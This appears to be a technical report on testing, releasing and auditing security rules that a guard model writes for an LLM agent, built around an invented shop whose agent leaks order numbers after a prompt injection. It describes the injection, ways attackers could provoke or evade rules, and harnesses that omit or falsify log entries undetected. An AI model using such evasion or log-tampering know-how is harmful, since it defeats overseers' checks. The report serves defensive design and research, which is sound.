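The customer also decides in advance what an automatic rule may do, because automatic deployment works only after the customer has created a placeholder rule with an action and a priority. The action could block the traffic, slow it down or ask visitors to prove they are human. The generated part of the rule determines which requests the action applies to. Google Cloud also recommends a higher-priority rule that allows important legitimate traffic, which works like a list of protected actions. For each request an automatic rule affects, the log records the alert that led to the rule, so staff can trace a complaint to that alert.

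A 1% limit on damaged outbound requests would prevent the invented shop's broadest redaction rule from taking effect automatically. That rule would remove the order number from all 180 courier requests, which make up 1.5% of the shop's 12,000 outbound requests. The rule would be within the limit if it exempted the courier.

But 1% is probably too high for the shop. During a flood, the whole website may fail, so losing 1% of visitors is a small loss by comparison. In the shop, a 1% limit would allow up to 120 damaged requests to stop six leaks. A limit of 0.1%, or 12 requests, would be more reasonable. The 0.5 confidence threshold is also better suited to an attack that is visibly overloading a service than to a suspected leak. Google's numbers are default settings and don't show which limits would work for a guard model.

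The placeholder rule is a more useful example for the shop. Staff could approve one permanent rule that holds requests to any host on a temporary block list. The guard model could add unregistered hosts to the list, each with its own expiry date, but couldn't change the response or the maximum duration. Even if an attacker completely misled the model, it could only delay requests to some unregistered hosts.

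### Sorting rules by the approval they need

The table below is this report's own way of combining these tests, not a published standard. It uses the invented shop's figures and assumes that the guard model already has enough evidence for each rule.

| Proposed rule | Approval | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hold requests to one unregistered host for the rest of the current task | Automatic | It affects one task, and staff can release the requests |
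| Hide a recognised password or access key from recipients not registered to receive it | Automatic | It uses a fixed format and leaves registered recipients alone |
| Block an unregistered host with no known legitimate traffic for all users | Automatic with expiry | It affects no recorded legitimate work, but a new partner may use the host later |
| Hold order numbers going to unregistered hosts after the agent has read an outside page | Automatic with expiry | It would have held only the six leaks, but it applies to every task |
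| Quarantine a suspicious memory entry and keep a copy | Automatic with expiry | Staff can restore the entry, but some tasks may need it meanwhile |
| Redact order numbers in every outbound request | Approval needed | It would damage 1.5% of requests, including all those to the courier |
| Block the supplier page for all users | Approval needed | It would interrupt 234 legitimate tasks, and an outsider could provoke it |
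| Block a registered partner | Approval needed | It could stop deliveries or payments, and an outsider could provoke it |
| Let a new host receive order numbers | Approval needed | It is an expansion |
| Add written guidance for the agent or guard model | Approval needed | Software can't prove that it is a narrowing |
| Change a standing rule, an approval test or a limit on automatic rules | Never generated | The guard model could remove its own restrictions |
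| Stop alerts or approval requests, or alter the audit log | Never generated | It could hide a leak or the harm from another rule |

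## Testing, activating and withdrawing a rule

A person who approves a rule can judge whether its purpose makes sense, but can't tell by reading it how it will affect thousands of requests. Software can test much of this before the rule takes effect. The operator should begin with checks that can't disrupt anyone's work, then enforce the rule for a small group, and then for everyone.

### The checks in order

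| Check | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Valid form | Misspelled properties, impossible values and slow patterns | A well-formed rule with the wrong meaning |
| Conflict with other rules | Rules that give opposite decisions on the same action | Rules that agree and are both wrong |
| Violation of standing rules | A forbidden permission, or a block on a protected action | Requirements nobody wrote down |
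| Replay test | False blocks and missed leaks in recorded traffic | New partners, and the agent's reaction to a refusal |
| Shadow mode | False blocks in current traffic, missing data and delays | The agent's reaction to a refusal |
| Limited release | Agents that get stuck, keep retrying or find a worse route | Rare tasks outside the chosen group |
| Full release | Problems that appear only in rare tasks or at full volume | Harm that nobody reports |

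A small mistake in how a rule is written can disable it without producing an error. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which checks tool calls against handwritten policies. One policy printed in the paper tests a tool's "integrality", but the property is called "integrity". This is probably a misprint, since the policies stopped attacks in the paper's tests. But live software that treated an unknown property as "no match" would accept such a rule and never apply it.

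Missing information can make a rule too permissive. In VEPA, the rule-writing system of Nguyen and colleagues, a property that the software can't determine gets the value "unknown". A rule that allows any data whose sensitivity isn't "confidential" would therefore allow data of unknown sensitivity, unless the rule also excludes "unknown".

Two valid rules can still conflict. Suppose the invented shop has a rule that allows order numbers to go to the courier, and the guard model proposes refusing every outside request that contains eight digits in a row. A courier request matches both. VEPA rejects any update that contains two rules $r$ and $r'$ with opposite decisions and overlapping scopes:

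$$d_r \neq d_{r'} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Scope}(r) \cap \text{Scope}(r') \neq \emptyset.$$

Other systems rank the rules instead. ClawGuard applies the strictest verdict, and SEAgent applies the most specific matching policy. Ranking gives every action a single verdict, but a new rule can overrule an old one without anybody noticing. The system should therefore warn the operator when rules overlap, even if it ranks them.

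A replay test would show that the eight-digit rule blocks all 180 courier requests. The recording used for the test should also include attacks, because some of HARD's rules disrupted legitimate work only during an attack.

Shadow mode also tests the rule on traffic that the guard model hadn't seen when it wrote the rule. The shop's agent makes about 2,800 outbound requests in a week, which is enough to reveal most of the common false blocks. But at six leaks a month, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that a given week contains no leak, so a week without apparent problems is weak evidence that the rule catches leaks.

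### Searching every modelled case

A replay test covers only actions that have already happened. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks a policy against every case its model can represent. It turns each proposed action and its context into a set of records, such as whether the action sends data out, whether the task permits the tool, and where an argument came from. Each record has a fixed list of possible values, so the number of combinations is finite.

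A language model drafts the policy from tool descriptions, ordinary tasks and failed runs. Z3, an SMT solver like the one in Progent, then looks for a case that the policy permits and a security requirement forbids. More exactly, it searches for records $r$ and a decision $v$ such that

$$\exists r,v:\; \text{Domain}(r) \wedge P(r,v) \wedge \neg A(r,v).$$

Here, $\text{Domain}(r)$ means that the records have legal values, $P(r,v)$ that the policy gives decision $v$, and $A(r,v)$ that this decision satisfies the requirement. If the solver finds such a case, the drafting model must revise the policy. ActGov deploys a policy only if no such case exists for any requirement. An administrator also reviews the policy, which then stays fixed while the agent works.

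The invented shop's combination rule would fail this check. Suppose software records three yes-or-no facts about each web request: whether it carries an order number, whether the shop has registered the host to receive order numbers, and whether the agent has read an outside page. The shop requires approval before any order number goes to an unregistered host, but the rule holds such a request only if the agent has read an outside page. The solver would find the one combination out of eight that the rule wrongly lets through, in which an order number goes to an unregistered host and the agent has read no outside page.

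A customer could cause this by pasting an attacker's address into the chat. None of the six leaks happened that way, so a replay test would have missed the gap. The shop can close it by dropping the condition about outside pages. On the recorded traffic, the broader rule would still hold only the six leaks.

The solver's guarantee covers the categories in its formal model, but not whether the language model assigns events to them correctly. In ActGov, a language model fills in some of the records, including where an argument came from and what role a recipient plays. If it mistakes an attacker's address for one the user supplied, the policy may permit the request even though the proof is correct. The proof also covers only the stated requirements. ActGov assumes that the user's original request is trustworthy, which isn't true of the shop's customer chats.

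Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose ordinary tasks often require the agent to act on information from outside content. GPT-5.5 drafted the policies over ten rounds, using half of the attack cases, and people reviewed the policies. The table shows results on the other half, without and with ActGov.

| Agent model | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn tasks completed | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo tasks completed |
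|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% |

The tasks in the table contained no attack. ActGov lowered the completion rate on these tasks by between 0 and 17 percentage points. It stopped almost every attack in other tests, although few had succeeded without it. On AgentDyn, agents protected by Progent completed at most 21.7% of the attack-free tasks, but ActGov had an advantage there because its policy writer had learned from cases in the same benchmark. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents protected by Progent completed 81.6% of the tasks, more than those protected by ActGov, and 0.8% of attacks on them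 succeeded.

The researchers also ran five rounds on AgentDyn without human review, using less training data. Attacks still succeeded at most 0.7% of the time. The agent completed 53.3% of ordinary tasks when DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the policy, but only 28.3% and 31.7% with the other two policy writers. The solver checks for forbidden permissions, so a policy that blocks too much can still pass, and only a replay test or real use will reveal the problem.

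### Choosing among several candidates

Nguyen and colleagues make the replay test part of the search for a rule. VEPA describes each event in eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. The operator tells the system which past decisions were right or wrong.

A larger language model uses the mistakes to propose a change. It can add, delete or rewrite a rule, split one that is too broad, or merge several that do the same job. Software first rejects changes with an invalid form or a conflict. It then measures how many of the mistakes the new policy repairs and how many correct decisions it breaks. If $C$ contains past events $e$ that the old policy decided correctly, with $y$ as the right answer, the regressions of a new policy $\pi$ are

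$$\text{Reg}(\pi)=\{(e,y)\in C : G_{\pi}(e)\neq y\},$$

where $G_{\pi}(e)$ is the new policy's decision. An event that no longer gets any decision counts as a regression too, so the model can't avoid the penalty by deleting a useful rule.

In the invented shop, banning the sending of order numbers to any outside host would fix six mistakes but break 180 correct decisions. Blocking the unknown host would fix the same six and break nothing, so it is clearly better. Often, though, one candidate fixes more mistakes while another breaks fewer correct decisions. VEPA keeps both and lets the language model try to improve either one, to avoid committing too early to a policy that looked good at first.

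VEPA considers up to 30 candidate policies, scores each on repairs and on preserving correct decisions, and chooses the one whose lower score is highest. It would choose a policy that scores 0.80 for repairs and 0.85 for preserving correct decisions over one that scores 0.95 and 0.60. This method gives both goals equal weight, so an operator who considers a leak much worse than a false block would need to change it.

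The main test combined three benchmarks into one stream of events, run over ten rounds. After each round, the researchers revealed the right answers for half the events. VEPA reached an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail, both of which store their lessons as prose. These figures count only events that VEPA's active rules covered, so they don't measure how well a complete guard would perform.

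VEPA held up well when the researchers reversed 10% of the revealed answers at random, scoring 0.81 against 0.77 for AGrail and 0.76 for LiSA. An attacker would choose which answers to corrupt, so the researchers also ran a test with all the false answers among prompt-injection examples. VEPA scored 0.83 in that test, only slightly ahead of the best alternative, apparently a conventional rule-learning program, which scored 0.81.

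The researchers removed one part at a time to see which mattered. They scored each version on the whole stream and counted an event without a decision as an error. Removing the checks for form and conflict lowered F1 by 0.13. Keeping only the newest candidate lowered it by 0.04, and activating every valid rule immediately, without waiting for evidence, lowered it by 0.03. Immediate activation gives more events a decision, so the lower score suggests that many of the extra decisions were wrong.

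### How much evidence is enough

Like LiSA, VEPA counts the cases that support a rule ($s$) and contradict it ($c$), and starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. Its estimate of the rule's true error rate $q$ is

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(1+c,\,1+s).$$

If the rule has made no errors, the probability that its true error rate exceeds $u$ is $(1-u)^{s+1}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives a 95% upper bound:

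$$u = 1-0.05^{1/(s+1)}.$$

With the invented shop's six correct matches, this comes to about 35%. Getting the bound below 10% takes 28 correct matches and no errors.

| Correct matches, no errors | Median error estimate | 95% upper bound | Time needed in the shop |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 9.4% | 34.8% | 30 days |
| 13 | 4.8% | 19.3% | 65 days |
| 28 | 2.4% | 9.8% | 140 days |
| 58 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 290 days |

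By default, VEPA activates a rule once the median estimate of its error rate falls below 5%, a much looser standard than a 95% bound. This takes 13 matches with no errors, about 32 with one error and about 51 with two. A newly activated rule may therefore have almost a 50% chance of a true error rate above 5%. Nguyen and colleagues chose this setting so that rules could take effect with little feedback. An operator can set a stricter standard, separately for rules that allow actions and rules that refuse them.

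These figures can still be too optimistic, because the examples that prompted a rule may also have been counted as evidence for it. Counting only matches that occur after the guard model writes the rule would prevent this but delay activation. The shop's six leaks all followed visits to one supplier page, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than six. VEPA also checks again after each round, which gives a weak rule several opportunities to pass by luck. When the language model rewrites a rule, VEPA recounts the evidence for the new version instead of carrying over the old score.

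The shop can't wait 140 days, since another 22 leaks would probably occur in that time. Although it can't be sure that nearly every match is a leak, it can expect few false blocks, because the rule matched none of the 11,994 clean requests. By the same calculation, the 95% upper bound on the share of clean requests the rule would stop is about 0.025%, or three requests in 30 days, assuming future traffic resembles past traffic.

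This justifies temporarily holding only the requests that carry order numbers to the unknown host. The guard model could do this immediately, while the broader rule about all unregistered hosts runs in shadow mode.

A hold also helps the shop gather evidence, because each staff decision shows whether the match was a leak. If the enforcement point refused the requests and nobody reviewed them, the shop would never learn which refusals were mistakes, and the rule would appear to have made none.

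### Whether rules should change while the agent is working

Zhang and colleagues freeze a policy after checking it, so that neither an attacker nor an error by the model can change it while the agent is working. Ji and colleagues prefer handwritten policies and fixed labels because these make decisions predictable and easier to audit. Nguyen and colleagues object that a frozen policy becomes outdated as tasks and attacks change.

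ActGov's own results support that objection. Zhang and colleagues took the policy developed on AgentDojo and applied it to AgentDyn, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent. The agent completed 10.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.0% under the policy developed for AgentDyn. When they applied the AgentDyn policy to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. No attack succeeded in either case. ActGov denies anything outside the task's permissions, so the frozen policies failed by blocking legitimate work.

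SEAgent would probably fail in the opposite way, because it allows any action that matches no policy. An unfamiliar kind of leak could continue until someone wrote a policy against it. The danger of freezing the rules depends heavily on what the system does when no rule applies.

In tests on AgentDojo, SEAgent stopped every attack, while 39.1% succeeded against an unprotected agent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, it produced only two false positives. Both occurred when the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest preventing these false positives by labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so this would also let text planted there influence sensitive actions.

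SEAgent's rules can also change at runtime. When a policy requires approval, the user can select "Always allow this pattern", and the system then writes a permanent rule that takes priority in later decisions. A single click can therefore expand what is allowed without a replay test, which is riskier than many changes a guard model might make. Ji and colleagues also hope that later systems will generate policies and labels automatically.

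VEPA's rules also stay fixed between updates, and its language model can't add new properties to the event format. If a leak depends on a property the format lacks, VEPA can't write a rule to recognise that leak.

The shop could reasonably freeze the event format, the standing rules and the tests, and release permanent rules only as complete, checked versions. Between releases, the guard model could still react to a leak within minutes by adding hosts to the temporary block list.

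### Two faulty updates that spread quickly

Security companies have long sent out new detection content faster than ordinary software, because attackers don't wait for a normal release. Two outages show what can go wrong when updates are distributed automatically after too few checks, though neither involved rules written by a language model.

CrowdStrike's Falcon program detects attacks on customers' computers. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released faulty detection content for Windows at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later. TechTarget reported in *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* that by then the update had put more than eight million Windows systems into restart loops.

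According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of one kind of detection rule had 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier tests and rules accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing field.

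The software that validated the rule also expected 21 fields, so it found no error. ActGov's proof has the same weakness, because a check against a model is only as reliable as the model's match to the real system. In the invented shop, a rule might test a "destination type" that the web fetcher supplies but the email tool doesn't. The operator should run every rule in the actual enforcement point and include, for each condition, at least one test whose result depends on that condition. CrowdStrike later added tests with specific values for every field.

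Past success also misled CrowdStrike, which says it trusted the new rules partly because four earlier ones of the same kind had worked. The company already released changes to the program itself in stages, starting with its own computers, but it didn't do the same for detection content.

Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 18 November 2025 in its network, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites. Its bot filter uses a file of traits that help a machine-learning model recognise automated visitors. Software generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. That day, a change to database permissions added duplicate entries to the file, which normally contained about 60 traits, and pushed it over a limit of 200. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it loaded the file.

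The older version kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Customers who used that score to block bots would have blocked many legitimate visitors, even though their rules hadn't changed, because the score was wrong. A guard model's rules could fail in the same way if a detector began to label every number as an order number, so the operator should test updates to detectors and partner registers just as it tests updates to rules.

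At first, good and bad files alternated depending on which part of the database produced them, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff initially suspected an attack. Logging the exact file version behind each failure would make such a pattern easier to recognise. Cloudflare now plans to check the files it generates as strictly as files from users.

### Releasing a rule in stages

After its outage, CrowdStrike began sending new content to a small group first, then to larger and larger groups. After each step, it waits while it collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous version.

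A small shop needs to choose carefully which requests a new rule covers first. If the invented shop applied the rule to a random 5% of requests, it would cover about 20 a day. Only six requests a day involve couriers, so the shop would need about ten days for a 95% chance of covering at least one of them. The sample would include a leak only about once every 100 days. The shop would learn more by applying the rule to all of one day's delivery conversations, which would contain about six courier requests.

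The shop should also assign whole conversations to the group rather than individual requests. Otherwise, an agent that received a refusal could try again, and the new request could fall outside the group and succeed. That would leak data and make it hard to tell how the agent handles refusals.

Before the release, the operator should decide which results would stop it. In the shop, one held courier request would be enough, because the replay test predicted none. A rise in repeated attempts or unfinished conversations would also be a reason to stop. The temporary hold on the unknown host should apply to every conversation during the release, so that a slow release doesn't leave most traffic unprotected.

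### Expiry, demotion and rollback

Staff should review a temporary hold's matches before it ends. In the shop, a month without matches would be strong evidence that something had changed, because the chance of that happening would be only about 1 in 400 if leaks were still occurring at the old rate. But the attacker might have moved to another host, so staff should check the supplier page and the shadow-mode results before letting the hold expire.

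Demotion removes a rule's power to decide but keeps the rule for study. VEPA demotes a rule automatically when new errors raise its estimated error rate above the limit. A rule that became active after 13 correct matches would lose this power after one error and need about 19 more correct matches to regain it. Under the stricter 95% standard, one error after 28 correct matches would raise the upper bound on the rule's error rate from just under 10% to about 15%.

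Automatically demoting a rule that blocks leaks can be dangerous. If customers could report false blocks directly, an attacker might need only one false complaint to remove a newly activated rule. It would be safer for the demoted rule to hold requests for staff instead of refusing them. A person could then investigate the complaint before allowing any data out.

Rollback restores an earlier version of the whole rule set. This is the quickest response when nobody knows which rule is causing the problem, but it also removes useful rules added since then. In the shop, it could lift the hold on the unknown host. The operator should therefore store temporary holds separately and be able to withdraw each rule individually.

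Before a rollback, the guard model also has to stop writing rules, since it could use the same evidence to write the same bad rule again. Cloudflare faced a similar problem because its software produced a new file every five minutes. At 14:24, almost three hours after the first errors, staff stopped the software from producing new files. They sent out an earlier file that worked and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and the remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

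Staff must still be able to roll back a rule when the enforcement point fails. During Cloudflare's outage, most customers couldn't log in to the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page relied on a service that had also failed. The invented shop should give staff a way to withdraw rules without going through the agent, the guard model or the enforcement point.

Withdrawing a bad update doesn't repair everything it broke. Ten days after withdrawing its update, CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of the level before the incident. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard again after the main fix. If the shop withdraws a rule that has been holding courier requests, it should therefore check that nobody has already sent the same order by another route, then release the requests gradually, starting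 with the most urgent deliveries.

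## Auditing generated rules

A rule that passes every test can still go wrong later. A partner may move to a new host, an update to a detector may change what counts as an order number, or an attacker may start to disguise the data. Someone has to check for these problems deliberately, and to do that they need records of what each rule did and why it exists.

### Three audits

An auditor can examine a single rule, the whole rule set, or the process that writes the rules. No standard specifies who should do this or how often, but the following would be reasonable for the invented shop.

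| Audit | Main question | Who does it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | Does it still stop the leak, and what else does it stop? | A member of staff who didn't approve it | A month after release, before any renewal and after a complaint |
| The rule set | Do the rules together leave gaps, or include some that do nothing? | The person responsible for security, with staff who know the affected work | Every three months, and whenever the agent gets a new tool |
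| The rule-writing process | Does the guard model keep writing bad rules, and do the checks catch them? | Someone outside the team that runs the guard model | Once a year, and after a change of model, prompt or detector |

Before opening any records, the auditor should decide exactly what to check. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Nobody can test this claim, because it doesn't name a period, a version of the policy or the records that would settle it. Zhao asks for four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

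One proven exception contradicts a claim that every relevant action complied with a rule. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every relevant action and that each one complied. If a necessary record is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor should name the missing record.

The shop might claim that its agent never sends order numbers to strangers. An auditor could check a more specific claim, such as "Between day 40 and day 70, the enforcement point applied version 2 of the rule and held every web request that carried an order number to an unregistered host."

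### What a rule's record should contain

The table fills in a record for that rule on day 70. The shop, the dates and the version numbers are all invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule text | Hold any web request that carries an order number to a host not registered to receive one |
| Triggering evidence | Six requests to HOST_1 in days 1 to 30, each after a visit to the supplier page, with references to six files in the evidence store |
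| Versions | Rule 2, guard model 4, prompt 17, order-number detector 9 |
| Test results | Replay of 12,000 requests: six leaks held, none of the 180 courier requests held. Shadow mode for seven days: one match, a leak. One-day limited release: no courier requests held |
| Approver | Head of customer support, day 38 |
| Scope | All conversations, web requests only |
| Start and expiry | Day 40 to day 130 |
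| Matches | Six by day 70, each with its time, tool, decision and the staff member's verdict |
| Later changes | Day 32: version 2 removed the condition about outside pages. Day 50: staff registered a second courier |

Staff can use the version numbers to find related mistakes. If prompt 17 turns out to produce patterns that are too broad, they can list every rule written with it. The last entry matters because registering a courier changes what the rule does without anyone editing it. The scope also shows that the rule doesn't cover email, which is a gap.

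A record of each rule match should identify the exact version of the rule. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed instructions on agents, stores this with every decision, along with the result of each condition it tested. In *AgentGuard*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe an interface that shows staff the matched rules and the final decision for each tool call, but they didn't test whether it helps anyone find a bad rule.

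Recording why each condition is there also helps. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a generator that attaches the relevant parts of the written policy to each rule. Ordinary software then checks whether the rule is missing any of the policy's conditions. For example, if the policy allows people to see only "their own records" and the rule doesn't check who owns the record, the software sends the rule back for correction.

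### Keeping leaked data out of the record

A careless record of a leak can expose the leaked data again. If the shop copied the six web addresses into the rule's record, anyone who could read the record would see the order numbers. The same values can get into the rule's text, test cases or block notice. For example, a guard model that responds to a leaked password by writing a pattern for that exact password stores the password in plain text.

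Replacing each value with an ordinary hash, a fixed-length code computed from it, isn't enough. An eight-digit order number has only 100 million possible values. A computer that tests 10 million a second could hash them all in ten seconds and see which one matches. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key $k$:

$$c = \text{HMAC}_k(\text{order number}).$$

Nobody can test guesses at an order number without the key. The same number still produces the same code, so an auditor can tell whether six leaks exposed six different orders or the same order six times. The shop should store the key outside the log, since anyone who has both can recover the numbers.

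An auditor sometimes needs the original request, for example to check whether a detector misread it. The shop can keep the full requests and the saved copy of the supplier page in a separate, encrypted evidence store that only two staff members can open, and log every access. The saved page may still contain the attacker's instructions, so nobody should ask an ordinary agent to summarise it.

An audit log can keep the record of a decision longer than the evidence behind it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions on a separate machine, deletes the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the decision and a hash of the content, so auditors can still verify the log. For short values such as order numbers, the hash should be keyed, or someone could recover the deleted content by guessing.

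### Making tampering and gaps visible

To reveal later edits, software can link the entries of a log in a hash chain. Each entry $r_i$ gets a hash that also depends on the hash of the previous entry:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i).$$

If someone changes an old entry in a hash-chained log, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes that follow. But someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute its hash and all later ones. The log can also lose its latest entries without causing a mismatch. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for assistants that can see a user's screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a log with the end cut off.

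The team can fix both problems by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the team, who stores it where the team can't change it. If the shop did this every hour, an employee could secretly rewrite at most the last hour of the log. An operator who deletes old entries must either keep enough hashes to verify the remaining ones or accept a date before which nobody can check the log, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026).

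None of these checks detects an event that never entered the log. The harness, the software that runs an agent, usually writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one harness omit the model's reply from its log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's hash chain verified all 28 false records.

Such gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the records lacked tool calls for this reason or because a call had an invalid argument.

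Careful reading doesn't reliably expose a false record either. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The researchers had much more success when software outside the harness kept a second log of everything that passed between the harness and the model. A program compared the two logs, looking for entries that appeared in only one. On one group of runs, for which the team had set all the rules in advance, the program detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

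Zhao proves a related limit. If the team under audit writes all the records, it could leave out a violation and the records would look the same as if it had never happened. No sound audit could then confirm that every action complied. The proof also covers signed and hash-chained logs, so *Mandato* claims too much when it states that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, unless "completeness" means only that no recorded entry is missing. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which also logs agents' actions, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

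In the invented shop, the second log could come from a network gateway run by the hosting provider. The gateway might record only the host and time of each encrypted request, but that would be enough to count them. If it recorded 412 requests in a day and the enforcement point recorded 409, three requests would have either bypassed the enforcement point or disappeared from its log. The shop would have to investigate before claiming that it had checked everything.

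### Auditing one rule

The auditor starts by replaying the old leaks through the current enforcement point, because a change to a detector or tool may have disabled a rule that passed this test before it was released. The auditor should also try variations of those leaks, which for the shop's rule might include a number with a space in it, an encoded number, a new host and an email. The email would get through because the rule covers only web requests, and the auditor should report this as a gap in the rule set.

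To estimate how many of a rule's blocks are false, suppose the auditor of a larger company checks 300 of them at random and finds that all were justified. A calculation like the one for a new rule's error rate gives an upper limit of $1-0.05^{1/300}$, so the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the rule's blocks are false. If one of the 300 had been false, the limit would be about 1.6%.

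This calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false block. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean cases is about 1.2%. The blocks also have to be a random sample of the whole period, because the latest 300 might all come from one unusual week, or from one agent that repeated the same refused request.

The shop's rule holds about six requests a month, so collecting 300 would take more than four years. Staff should simply review every one.

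Finding no false blocks among the blocked requests doesn't show that the rule stops leaks. Suppose the attacker starts encoding the order numbers and the detector no longer recognises them. The rule then matches nothing, so the auditor finds no false blocks, while six leaks a month continue among the allowed requests.

The auditor therefore has to sample allowed requests as well, but leaks are so rare that a simple random sample will probably miss them unless it is large. With six leaks in 12,000 requests, a random sample of 300 has only about a 14% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 4,700 requests.

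Reviewing the tasks where leaks are likely is more efficient. If the supplier page is still the source, reviewing the 240 tasks a month that read it would cover all six leaks. The auditor could also check requests to unregistered hosts and unusually long web addresses. A small random sample is still worthwhile, because a new kind of leak may not involve the supplier page.

### Redundant, hidden and unused rules

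A guard model can add rules faster than people remove them, so the rule set may fill up with rules that have no effect. A rule is redundant if removing it changes no decision. If $D_P(a)$ is the decision that rule set $P$ gives on action $a$, then rule $r$ is redundant when

$$D_P(a) = D_{P \setminus \{r\}}(a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

A hidden rule has no effect because rules with higher priority always decide first. For example, a standing permission to read any web page overrides a generated block on the supplier page. Staff might see the block in the list and believe that it protects them.

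For typed conditions, an SMT solver can search all possible actions for one whose decision would change if a rule were removed. A simpler test is to remove the rule from a copy of the rule set and replay recorded traffic through the copy, which also shows which recorded actions depend on the rule.

Testing rules by removing one at a time can be misleading when two rules stop the same leaks. The invented shop has a temporary hold on the unknown host and the broader rule about all unregistered hosts. Removing either one changes nothing on the first 30 days of traffic, because the other still holds all six leaks. An auditor who deleted both as useless would let all six through. After each deletion, the auditor should rerun the test on the remaining rules.

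The temporary hold is not always redundant. If someone registered the unknown host by mistake, the broader rule would stop applying to it, but the temporary hold would still apply. A solver would not detect this if it treated the register as fixed, so it should also check possible changes to the register.

A rule may never match because the threat is gone, because the rule is broken, or because it protects against something rare. The auditor can detect a broken rule by running an action that should trigger it in the test copy. If the rule works, whether to keep it depends on how much harm it could prevent, so a rule against sending out the whole customer database is worth keeping even if it never matches.

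The tests need checking too. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a system with fixed logical rules for tool calls, recommends mutation tests, in which someone deliberately damages a rule to see whether any test fails. In the shop, the auditor could delete the words "not registered to receive one". The rule would then hold all the courier requests, so at least one test should fail. If none did, the auditor would need to add a courier request to the test suite.

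### Auditing the process that writes rules

*Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that audits its safety checks as it writes them. When EVOLVE meets a new risk, a language model writes a small Python program to check for it. EVOLVE merges the program with a similar one if it can, runs the result in isolation and sends it to an auditor. The auditor looks for mistakes in the logic and for ten known types of security weakness, such as letting an attacker run commands or writing sensitive data to a log. The auditor can repair a program up to three times, and EVOLVE discards the program if it still fails.

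The auditor has its own instructions but uses the same underlying model as the rest of the system. Published audit results cover DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o. On average, over 20% of first drafts contained at least one of the ten weaknesses the model had been instructed to avoid. Auditing reduced the share of rules with a weakness from 44.78% to 8.20% on programming tasks with DeepSeek, and from 15.89% to 1.87% on finance tasks with GPT-4o.

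A language model also judged whether each program was vulnerable, so the improvement could partly reflect repairs that satisfied the judge without removing the weaknesses. To check this, four security researchers inspected 360 programs from before the repairs and 360 from after, without seeing the model's verdicts. They found weaknesses in 86 of the earlier programs and 26 of the later ones, which confirms that the repairs helped.

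The researchers and the model agreed on 90.8% to 97.5% of the programs, depending on the test set and the stage. Agreement was high partly because most programs were safe. After the repairs, a judge that called every program safe would have agreed with the researchers about 93% of the time. The model missed 12 of the 86 vulnerable programs before the repairs and 6 of the 26 after them. A separate check used equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases and covered both EVOLVE's audits and its final safety verdicts. Agreement with human experts in that check was lower, at 80% to 83%.

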